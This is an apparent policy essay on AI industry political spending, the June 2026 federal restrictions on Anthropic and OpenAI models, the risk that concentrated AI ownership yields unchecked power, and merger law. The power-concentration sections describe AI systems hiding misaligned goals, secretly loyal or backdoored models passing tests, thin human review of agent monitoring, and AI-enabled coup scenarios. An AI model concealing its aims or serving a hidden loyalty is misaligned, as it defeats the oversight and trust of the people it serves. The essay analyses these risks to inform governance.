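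Many Republicans lost that night in races where AI money played no part. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of the Democrats' victory to anger about data centres, and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Graham might have lost by more without the advertisements. But a group that wants politicians to fear it needs visible victories, and Leading the Future had few. Most of the Republicans that Public First backed also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

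Super PACs may still influence legislators in ways that election results don't show. A legislator who saw $8 million spent on Bores's race may decide not to sponsor an AI bill for fear of similar spending, and nobody would record that decision. Bachrach and Baratz described this kind of hidden power. White argues that much of Fairshake's hold over Congress came from such fear and that its defeats have weakened that hold. Fairshake and other crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won. Members of Congress who want to regulate AI can now point to his example as well as Bores's.

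### The federal action of June 2026

In his second year, Trump surprised some of the investors who had backed him to keep government away from AI. On 2 June 2026 he signed the order, described earlier, that set up a voluntary 30-day review of advanced models before their release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated it as a sharp change of direction. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order*, reported that it was much softer than the industry's lobbyists had feared. Both descriptions are fair, because the order was worse for investors than having no review but better than the earlier draft. A score for their influence therefore depends on which of these the order is compared with.

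According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a release. But ten days later the government used export-control law to block one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a directive at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company says it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

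The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards, that made Fable look for flaws in software. It replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them too. The administration blamed Anthropic, and a senior official said the company's response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic on the technical question. A group of cybersecurity executives asked the administration to lift the directive because they thought it could help America's adversaries (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026).

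OpenAI then limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report. On the same day, 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, remained unavailable. A CNBC story from July, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), reported that the administration was deciding who could use the newest models, but a White House official denied that it approved releases. The restrictions on Fable were temporary, and Anthropic was selling a newer version to the public by November.

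Techdirt argued that Trump was now shutting down the technology his investor backers had claimed to be protecting, and that they had really wanted access and power. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry reeling after betting heavily on Trump. There is good evidence that investors lost in June. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, on top of their gifts to Leading the Future, and the government still restricted OpenAI's product. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in OpenAI, and Founders Fund and Sequoia had invested in both companies. These investors' own companies lost the right to choose their customers, which would be unlikely if investors controlled AI policy.

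Officials' fear of cyberattacks explains the decisions against Anthropic and OpenAI better than a wish to punish Anthropic for its rivals' benefit. Anthropic, the first target, was already in conflict with the administration, and Sacks blamed Amodei for alarming Washington about Mythos in April. But restricting OpenAI two weeks later makes little sense if the aim was to help Anthropic's rivals.

The June action does not rule out another kind of favouritism. Well-connected investors lost control over the policy in June, but their connections may have become more useful for getting exceptions to it. Under a published law, a company can read the rules and challenge an official who breaks them. When officials decide company by company, personal access to them matters more. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written an AI bill, complained: "No law. No process. No oversight." Altman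 spoke to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about the new model two days before OpenAI announced its limited release.

### Who is capturing whom

By the autumn, leaders of the biggest AI companies were asking for rules. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

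Critics of Andreessen Horowitz also use "regulatory capture" for the opposite behaviour, paying to keep rules weak. Economists recognise both forms. George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out, which is the theory behind the Little Tech Agenda. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss add in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that companies can capture a regulator by weakening its rules. Before calling something capture, they ask for evidence that an industry deliberately turned regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A company's support for a rule is not enough evidence, because a rule can benefit the company and still protect the public.

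Sacks's accusation has some basis. Testing and resident evaluators would cost a newcomer roughly as much as they would cost Anthropic, making it harder to start another frontier company. A government that relies on the leading companies for expertise may also come to see the risks as they do. Other parts of the plan make little sense for a company trying to protect its lead. A compulsory wait would hold back whoever has the strongest model and give competitors time to catch up. Power to block training would let officials stop Anthropic's most valuable work, and Anthropic had learned in June how suddenly they might use such power. Even so, its statement that month supported a power to block unsafe models, provided Congress wrote a fair and transparent process into law.

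Congress has not passed this plan, so nobody has yet used it to capture a regulator. If it passed, the risk of capture would depend more on the regulator's design than on the motives of the people proposing it. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, through which the leading AI companies would police themselves, much as American stockbrokers do. This arrangement, which the administration has considered, carries a greater risk of capture because the companies with the most expertise would have the best chance of writing the rules.

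The donors' positions have also become less clear. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Brockman has now called for limits on AI and helped to pay for a campaign against politicians who write AI safety laws. The two positions are compatible if he trusts agreements between companies, or federal rules, more than state laws. The donors could show that they support limits on AI by spending Leading the Future's remaining $20 million on candidates who would make those limits binding.

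## The argument from concentrated ownership to unchecked power

The government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in June 2026, so the companies' owners did not have unchecked power then. The argument that a few owners could gain such power is about more capable AI, which would do the work of the engineers, soldiers and civil servants whose cooperation every leader now needs.

### What counts as power concentration

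Power is concentrated when a few people can make decisions that bind many others and that courts, voters, rivals and staff cannot stop or reverse. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how far AI models help users who want to shift power, cites Stead and Hobbs's definition of the extreme case, in which some people acquire power, others lose theirs, and the first group entrenches itself. The world is a long way from that. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1 per cent.

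Power concentration differs from milder conditions in how many people have to cooperate before a decision takes effect, and in who can reverse the decision if it turns out badly.

| Condition | What it means | Whose cooperation it needs | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | A few companies make most of the sales | Staff, suppliers and customers | Competition authorities, new rivals, customers who switch |
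| Wealth inequality | A few people own most of the assets | Everyone the rich pay to work for them | Legislators, through taxes |
| Ordinary lobbying | People pay to persuade officials | The officials | Voters and later governments |
| Power concentration | A few people make decisions that bind everyone else | Hardly anyone outside the group | Nobody, or nobody for a very long time |

Market concentration can come close to power concentration. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) reviews the effects of market concentration on rights in the European Union and concludes that a company's size does not in itself violate rights. The danger is greatest when people need a service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. If an AI firm cut off a hospital that relied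 on its models, gave no reason and heard no appeal, the hospital would be at the firm's mercy. But a legislature could still make the firm give reasons and hear appeals, so this would fall short of power concentration.

### An argument with four premises

The argument about ownership runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will give great economic, political or military power to whoever directs it.
2. A few firms will have it.
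3. A few owners can direct those firms.
4. Courts, governments, rivals and staff will not stop them.

Concentrated ownership therefore creates a risk of unchecked power.

The conclusion is only about a risk, so no premise has to be certain, but all four have to be true together. If each premise had an even chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be about 6 per cent. But the premises are linked, because a firm far ahead of its rivals would also be harder to stop. If the fourth premise were 90 per cent likely given the first three, the figure would be about 11 per cent. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not support the whole sequence. The warning applies here because the evidence that few firms have advanced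 AI is far stronger than the evidence that nobody could stop them.

### Power for whoever directs the AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the most detailed case for the first premise. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, so the two sources are not independent.

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person, if AI by then used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Each copy could work every hour of the year, roughly five times as long as a full-time employee, so together they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. These numbers are speculative, but a much smaller AI workforce could still change what a leader can do alone. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people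 at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Leaders of such organisations have to convince many people that the work is worth doing, or at least acceptable, whereas leaders with an AI workforce might only have to give instructions.

Forethought stressed in its April 2025 report that AI would have to become far more capable before any of this could happen. AI research has since moved quickly in that direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

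Ruling a country takes more than the ability to do research, however. AI systems run on chips and electricity that other people supply, and a robot army needs factories. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate, and that this could fall below $1, but only after mass production and a great deal of technical progress. 80,000 Hours also accepts that some abilities, such as persuasion, may have a low upper limit, so a system far better than people at mathematics might be only slightly better at persuading them.

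The premise also depends on AI doing what its owner wants. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to pursue the wrong goals. A system with the wrong goals might soon take power from anybody who had used it to seize control. Forethought replies that this risk would deter people only if they noticed the problem. An AI that hid its aims would look obedient, and a coup that relied on it might succeed for a while.

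Making AI reliably obedient would not remove the danger either. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) point out in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* that a faction could fully control AI systems that the lawful authorities could no longer direct. Better control methods would even give a would-be dictator one less reason to hesitate.

The first premise is most plausible for economic power, because companies can already replace some skilled work with AI. It is less certain for military power, because there it depends on armed forces letting AI control weapons without people.

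### Whether a few firms will keep the lead

As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink, partly because training costs keep rising and partly because a government might merge the projects for security. It also expects AI that can do AI research to speed up progress, which could widen the lead of the first company to build it.

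If the growth rate of AI capabilities keeps rising, the leading company's advantage can grow even while its lead in time stays the same. Suppose that one company is always three months behind the leader. If capabilities double every four months, which Pistillo and colleagues give as the approximate current rate, the leader will always be about 1.7 times as capable. Suppose instead that the growth rate keeps rising, so that capability is proportional to 1 divided by the number of months left before some very advanced level. When the leader has 12 months left, the follower has 15, and the leader is 1.25 times as capable. When the leader has one month left, the follower has four, and the leader is four times as capable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this property of accelerating growth to argue that a small early lead could become a lasting one.

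Growth may not keep accelerating, though. Researchers could run short of chips or good ideas, and competitors could copy the leader's methods. Rising costs have not yet left one company alone at the frontier, because investors have given both OpenAI and Anthropic more than $100 billion. In this respect, venture investors and their partners have so far helped preserve competition.

Outsiders may not be able to tell how close the competition is, because companies use new models internally for months before releasing them and may never release the most dangerous abilities. The limited releases of June 2026 gave only a few approved customers access. The evidence therefore supports the premise that a few firms will have the best AI, but it does not show that one firm will have it alone. That would be much more dangerous, because several firms can compete with and expose one another.

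### Whether owners direct the firms

If "owners" means investors, the third premise is mostly false. Most investors in the leading AI companies cannot choose the board, let alone decide how a model behaves. Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, rather than investors, as the people most likely to stage a coup. The people it names can all give orders to an organisation.

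Forethought explains how power could collect in a few hands inside an AI company without anybody planning it. As models become more dangerous, the company restricts employees' access to them for safety. The chief executive asks for an exemption, perhaps to speed up the work. AI then takes over research, so fewer people need access. The chief executive also has a large say in which projects get computing power. Each decision has an ordinary business reason, but together they may leave one person in control of a large AI workforce that nobody else can inspect.

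Ownership still matters because other shareholders cannot vote out a chief executive who holds most of the votes. A more accurate third premise would therefore be that a few executives can direct AI firms, and that some of them hold enough votes to be very hard to remove. Under that premise, Amazon's large stake in Anthropic is less worrying than the founders' much smaller stake.

### Whether anybody could stop them

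Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can leak documents and workers can strike. Forethought is mainly concerned that AI could replace all of them with systems that obey one person.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a powerful rival hurries to replace soldiers with AI-controlled robots. The manufacturers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which should come first if the two conflict. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey. The robots need not make up the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene. Forethought accepts that armed forces will be cautious about such weapons, but thinks fear of losing a war could overcome their caution.

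AI companies are much further along. According to Pistillo and colleagues, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of their work each week, and people read about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, the agents must produce 50 to 100 million a week, and people read at most one in a million. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly that harmful behaviour by the AI could go unnoticed, but employees would be just as unlikely to notice if an executive ordered the agents to do something improper.

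Employees would also lose bargaining power. When OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in November 2023, the board could have ignored them more easily if AI had been doing most of the research. But the staff were defending their chief executive, so employees' bargaining power has not always been a check on the person in charge.

People still make the most important decisions at these companies, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues judge that companies have handed over less to AI here than in any other area. But those people are mostly senior, so keeping humans involved at the top does not spread power very widely.

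#### AI with a hidden loyalty

People who are still trying to supervise AI could miss a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts a model as secretly loyal if somebody has intentionally made it advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing this. The loyalty could be narrow, so that the model takes one fixed action when given a certain phrase, or broad, so that the model judges for itself when and how to help.

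The broad kind could spread from a company to an army. A chief executive who had replaced most engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next model secretly loyal. That model would help build its successors and give them the same loyalty. Years later, the armed forces might buy weapons running on one of these successors. The weapons would pass every test and behave normally until the executive gave an order.

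There is evidence for parts of this argument. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can already train secret loyalties into publicly available models, and that tests that examine only a model's answers can miss them. They also cite a leading model in public use that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour would count as a secret loyalty only if someone had put it there on purpose.

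Nobody has shown that such a loyalty could survive several generations of models and a military inspection. Detection methods will probably improve too. Kwon and colleagues think defenders have one advantage because a secret loyalty has to serve somebody in particular, so investigators know what kind of pattern to look for. Forethought worries that the company with the most advanced AI might be the only one able to inspect its own systems properly.

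#### Governments that no longer need workers

Voters might lose influence without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need their citizens' work, taxes and military service. It compares a future AI economy with states funded by oil, which can use the revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal. These states also need less tax from their citizens, who in turn take less part in politics. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) predicts a similar result if governments come to rely mainly on taxing AI instead of workers.

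In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described how this might look in a democracy. Elections continue, and the candidate who promises the most generous benefits wins, while a small group of very rich people decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what the public believes. Voters accept this because they are getting richer.

Norway is the usual counterexample, since it has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that Norway pays its oil profits into a national fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. The paper also estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, technology that reduced workers' share of national income would raise wages. Wages can rise even as the share falls because total income can grow faster than the share shrinks. But the paper warns of political dangers if workers own little of the capital.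 Norway also still needs its people to work, so it cannot show how a democracy would fare if its government no longer needed their labour.

#### Courts and governments

Courts and governments are the best reason to doubt the fourth premise today. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that concentration in AI infrastructure "will be nearly impossible to reverse once established". Yet in June 2026 a single government letter made Anthropic switch off its two newest models. Two months later, a judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company. Both the company and the government were therefore still subject to outside checks.

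These checks worked because people obeyed. Anthropic's staff switched the models off, and courts rely on officials to carry out their rulings. If AI systems did those jobs and answered to one person, a court order might have no effect. A government also has to know what a company is doing before it can step in. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies' disclosures about how much of their research they have automated are voluntary, occasional and based on each company's own measures.

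Some developers want the AI itself to refuse to help anybody seize power illegitimately. *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which Anthropic uses to train its models, tells Claude to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. This would restore something like the soldier's refusal. But Anthropic writes the document and trains the model. An article in Lawfare argues that the constitution understates where the power to shape Claude's behaviour lies, and Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, objects that a company can be thoughtful without being accountable. AI companies also give some employees versions of their models with few safeguards, so a refusal by the public version would not stop a determined insider. It would still protect against customers who use the public version, including government departments.

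The fourth premise is therefore false now, but it could become true if companies and armies replaced most of the people who can refuse, and did so before anyone had built other safeguards.

### What surveyed experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and see the others' anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The survey covered 24 risks, but each expert estimated the severity only of those they knew about.

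For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

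On average, the experts gave "power centralization" an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12.1 to 24.8. With precautions, the figure fell to 11 per cent. Of all the experts, 23.5 per cent put it among the three risks that concerned them most. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent.

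The 18 per cent covers more than the chance that a few owners will gain unchecked power. The category's full name is "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its definition includes growing inequality. An expert who expected AI to make the rich richer and cost everybody else $100 billion could have called that a catastrophe. That sum is a low threshold for a worldwide disaster, since it is smaller than OpenAI's funding round of early 2026.

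Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Most participants (79 per cent) were from Europe or North America. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports similar concern in a smaller European exercise, where 55 per cent of panellists were especially concerned about concentration of power as a risk to democracy, compared with 46 per cent for disinformation.

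These surveys show that many specialists take power concentration seriously, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely it is, and no evidence of whether ownership would cause it.

### Four cases

The role of ownership is easier to see in particular cases. In each, we can ask who holds the power and whether spreading the shares among more people would help.

Suppose a fund owns 1 per cent of every frontier AI firm and has no votes. At their listing valuations, its stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX alone would be worth about $32 billion. The fund's managers would be very rich and could spend heavily on politics, but they could not tell either company what to build. Dividing those two stakes equally among a million savers would give each of them $32,000 without changing who runs the companies.

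Spreading ownership of AI companies on a much larger scale could give people something to live on if AI made most jobs unnecessary. Owning shares would not fully replace the power that workers have now, because shareholders cannot go on strike, and their dividends would continue only as long as the people in charge respected property rights.

The founders of one firm hold 50.1 per cent of its votes, so they can win any ordinary shareholder vote, however widely the other shares are spread. If some of the founders' votes moved to other shareholders, a dangerous chief executive could be removed, provided the shareholders found out in time and wanted to act. They might not want to, since a company that was gaining enormous power would probably also be making them a lot of money.

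The founders still need thousands of employees, outside suppliers of computing power, paying customers and the government's permission, so their position does not yet amount to concentrated power. It could if AI replaced most of the staff and the company gained a long lead over its rivals.

Suppose a partner in a venture fund takes charge of buying military AI for the government and keeps a stake in one of the suppliers. The partner's power would come from the public office, and the stake would be a motive to misuse it. If the partner sold the shares to the public, the motive would mostly disappear, but the next person in the office would have the same power. Congress would still decide how much to spend, and losing bidders could sue, as SpaceX and Palantir once did.

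This is a serious conflict of interest, but other people can reverse the decisions. Reversing them would become harder if the armed forces came to depend on one company's AI both to run their weapons and to check them for hidden loyalties. For this reason, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers.

**A government takes command of a privately owned firm.** The shareholders keep their shares and perhaps their dividends, but officials decide what the company's AI does. The Pentagon's threat in February 2026 to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions was a small step in this direction. Distributing the shares more widely would not prevent this, because officials would control the AI no matter who owned the company.

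Spreading out voting control might even make things worse. A founder whom shareholders cannot dismiss can refuse an improper government order even if refusing would cost the company billions. A manager who answers to thousands of investors would be under more pressure to give in. A founder's control can therefore limit the concentration of state power, but only if the founder is willing to use it that way.

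The literature contains two fictional scenarios of such a takeover, which end with different people in charge. In Forethought's scenario, the US government merges all advanced AI work into one project in 2030. The project's head replaces its researchers with AI, builds a secret loyalty into later models and finally uses military robots to surround the White House. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, a council of officials and company executives directs the merged project. One company has only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the AI that advises the council, and it gradually gets its way without breaking any obvious rule. Both scenarios begin when a government puts all the best AI in one project to protect the country.

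Of the four cases, spreading ownership helps most when the concern is who gets the money, and hardly helps when the concern is who gives the orders.

### Several rivals or access for everyone

If one dominant AI project is the greatest danger, several well-funded companies should make everybody safer. A company that tried to seize power would face others with similar AI, which could expose the attempt or help the authorities resist it. Forethought agrees that the risk is significantly higher with a single project, and recommends against merging projects unless this is necessary to reduce other dangers. On this view, investors who fund competing frontier companies benefit the public, whatever their motives.

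Rivalry may also limit what powerful people can do with AI propaganda. *Polarization by Design* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which an elite needs majority support for its policies and AI makes persuasion cheaper. A single elite has a reason to keep the public divided, because it can then win a majority more easily when circumstances change. When two elites compete, each may prefer a more united public that its opponent cannot easily win over. However, the results for two elites are less certain, and competition can also increase division.

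Competing companies can restrain one another, but competition also pushes each of them to remove people from the work, and staff can then lose their power to restrain their own leaders. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that Claude spends about 80 per cent of its working sessions waiting for a human. In a ten-hour session, halving that eight-hour wait would cut the total to six hours, making the session 1.7 times as fast. Removing the wait entirely would cut the total to two hours, making the session five times as fast as the original. The last human checks are therefore the most tempting to drop, and a company that keeps them may fall behind one that doesn't.

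A more radical answer is to give everybody access to the most capable AI, so that nobody has a special advantage. But the same systems might help a small group make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. 80,000 Hours accepts that giving one developer exclusive control would reduce this danger, and that the developer would have less reason to cut corners on safety to beat a rival. It doubts that exclusive control is worth the risk, partly because the contest to become the sole developer could be reckless.

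Both Forethought and 80,000 Hours would prefer developers to share ordinary abilities widely and give several trusted bodies, such as legislatures and independent auditors, access to the dangerous ones. The restricted releases of June 2026 kept powerful models away from most potential attackers, but they also let one administration choose who could use them. Under a shared system, no single official or executive would make that choice. The outside bodies would need enough computing power and expertise to use these abilities, and enough independence to report what they found.

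## Competition law and company rules as limits on owners

Spreading shares more widely does little to change who controls a company, so a remedy aimed at owners has to change who has the votes, who sits on the board or how many independent companies exist. Competition authorities can block acquisitions and stop companies from sharing directors, company charters can limit founders' control, and governments can buy shares or their own computers. In the argument about unchecked power, these remedies mostly weaken the premises that only a few firms will have advanced AI and that a few people can direct those firms.

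### Why merger law missed most AI deals

Merger control lets an authority examine a purchase and block it if it would harm competition. It could stop a large technology company from buying an AI developer that might have become its rival, and so keep more firms at the frontier. But the authority can act only if the deal legally counts as a merger. Authorities in the United Kingdom, Germany, Brazil and the European Union have reviewed deals between AI developers and technology companies since late 2023. Vaithyanathan (2026) points out in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* that nearly all of these deals fell outside merger law.

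| Deal | Authority | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Germany, 2023 | Not covered | OpenAI did little business in Germany when Microsoft gained its influence |
| | EU, 2024 | No formal investigation | Microsoft did not control OpenAI |
| | UK, 2025 | Not covered | Strong influence, but not control |
| Microsoft and Mistral | UK, 2024 | Not covered | Too little influence |
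| | Brazil, 2026 | Dismissed | Stake under 5 per cent, no evidence of harm |
| Amazon and Anthropic | UK, 2024 | Not covered | Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | UK, 2024 | Not covered | Too little influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | UK, 2024 | Cleared | Harm to competition unlikely |
| | EU, 2024 | No decision | Referral by member states closed |
| | Germany, 2024 | Not covered | A takeover in effect, but Inflection had few German users |
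| | Brazil, 2026 | Cleared | Harm to competition unlikely |
| Google and Character.AI | Brazil, 2026 | Dismissed | No duty to notify, and a late review would have had little use |
| Nvidia and Run:ai | Brazil, 2026 | Dismissed | Too little turnover in Brazil |

To review an investment under merger law, a competition authority usually has to show that the investor gained enough power over the other company and that the business is large enough in the authority's own country. An investor can avoid review by buying influence in a startup before it grows. The Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, a notice from Germany's competition authority, dates the start of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI to 2019, or 2021 at the latest. German law requires only influence of this kind, not control. But OpenAI had no substantial business in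 Germany until 2023, and by then Microsoft's influence was no longer new.

British officials had the same problem. In 2019 they thought OpenAI too young to be worth investigating, and a four-month limit later stopped them from going back. But British law recognises three levels of power over a company: material influence over its policy, the ability to control that policy, and outright voting control. Moving up a level can count as a new merger, so officials could still act if Microsoft had since gained more power over OpenAI. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) therefore opened an inquiry after Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023.

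The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) gives the fullest public account of how much power an investor without a board seat can have. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before the public did. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff also played an important part. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft could not materially influence its policy, then gave examples of Microsoft's leverage over five critical inputs, the names of which the published decision redacts. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but could not determine what OpenAI did, because OpenAI had found other investors and computing suppliers against Microsoft's interests.

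Microsoft had loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power only six weeks before the decision, which counted in its favour. The inquiry may have encouraged the change, though OpenAI's need for more computing power would also explain it. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports critics' theory that government pressure to put economic growth first had influenced the outcome.

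Anthropic's investors had non-voting stakes and cloud contracts, which are even harder to fit into merger law. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, Amazon could advise Anthropic on important business matters and had to be told first of any possible change of control, so it could make a counteroffer. The CMA never decided whether this amounted to influence, because the deal fell below the thresholds for review. Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million, and the two companies together supplied less than a quarter of any relevant British market. At Anthropic's present size, a similar deal would probably meet the turnover test.

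Some of these rights are also hard to find. Google's rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* shows that officials learned of them only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the employees of Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, and licensed its technology without buying the company. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) treats the deal as equivalent to a takeover, worth more than €400 million, but Pi had too few German users for a review. Brazil's authority, CADE, used a special power to review the deal although the companies' Brazilian turnover was below the usual minimum. Baumert's *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification* (2026) reports that CADE then found no likely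 harm. The case shows that a wider test for which deals can be reviewed need not lead to more prohibitions. CADE also opened investigations into Google's deals with two other AI startups, Windsurf and Hume AI.

US law is broader because it lets authorities challenge the purchase of a minority stake that may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer doesn't gain control. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, argues that this applies to Microsoft's 27 per cent stake in OpenAI. But companies generally have to notify the government in advance only when they buy voting shares, which excludes stakes like Amazon's in Anthropic. The law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy wrote in May, in Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026), that American agencies had signalled concern about the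 partnerships but taken no enforcement action. The law may still have helped AI developers to bargain. Shishene Jing, who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's study of the partnerships, notes that OpenAI threatened to bring an antitrust case over its cloud commitments. OpenAI has since signed a cloud deal with Amazon.

### Proposals to widen the net, and one to narrow it

The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines in December 2026 for deals notified from January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU* describes how the April draft covered common ownership and minority stakes without control. However, the guidelines cover only how officials assess mergers they can already review. EU merger law still requires a change of control, so the purchase of a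 non-voting stake in an AI firm would not normally qualify for review.

Andreas Mundt, head of Germany's Bundeskartellamt, has proposed lowering the threshold for reviewing deals from €400 million to €300 million, according to Noerr's *Aqui-hire*, a law firm's analysis. This would not have made the Inflection deal reviewable, since it was already worth more than €400 million. Relaxing the requirement for substantial business in Germany, which is also under discussion, might have allowed a review.

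In 2026 the British government proposed making its tests more predictable by restricting officials to a fixed list of factors, such as a shareholding of 15 per cent or more, when they look for material influence (Mondaq, *Refining the UK competition regime*). Davis Polk expects officials to keep wide discretion because the factors are broad (*Major changes to UK merger control proposed*). A closed list could still be a weakness if the next AI partnership uses a kind of contract that the list omits. In May the government confirmed that it would legislate (Norton Rose Fulbright, *Pushing ahead*).

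Vaithyanathan lists proposals that go much further, banning cloud companies from developing their own foundation models and chip designers from investing in AI developers. These bans would remove the suppliers' conflicts of interest, but they might leave fewer frontier firms. Krishnamurthy warns that Microsoft might have put its money into its own models if it had been unable to invest in OpenAI. A milder rule covering all substantial influence would also apply to a lot of ordinary investment, and officials would have to work out which deals were dangerous.

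### Directors on competing boards

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 US competition law, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, without requiring proof of harm. The rule weakens the premise that a few people can direct the leading firms, since it removes an easy way for one investor to steer two rivals. It is also easy to enforce, because the director usually resigns from one board.

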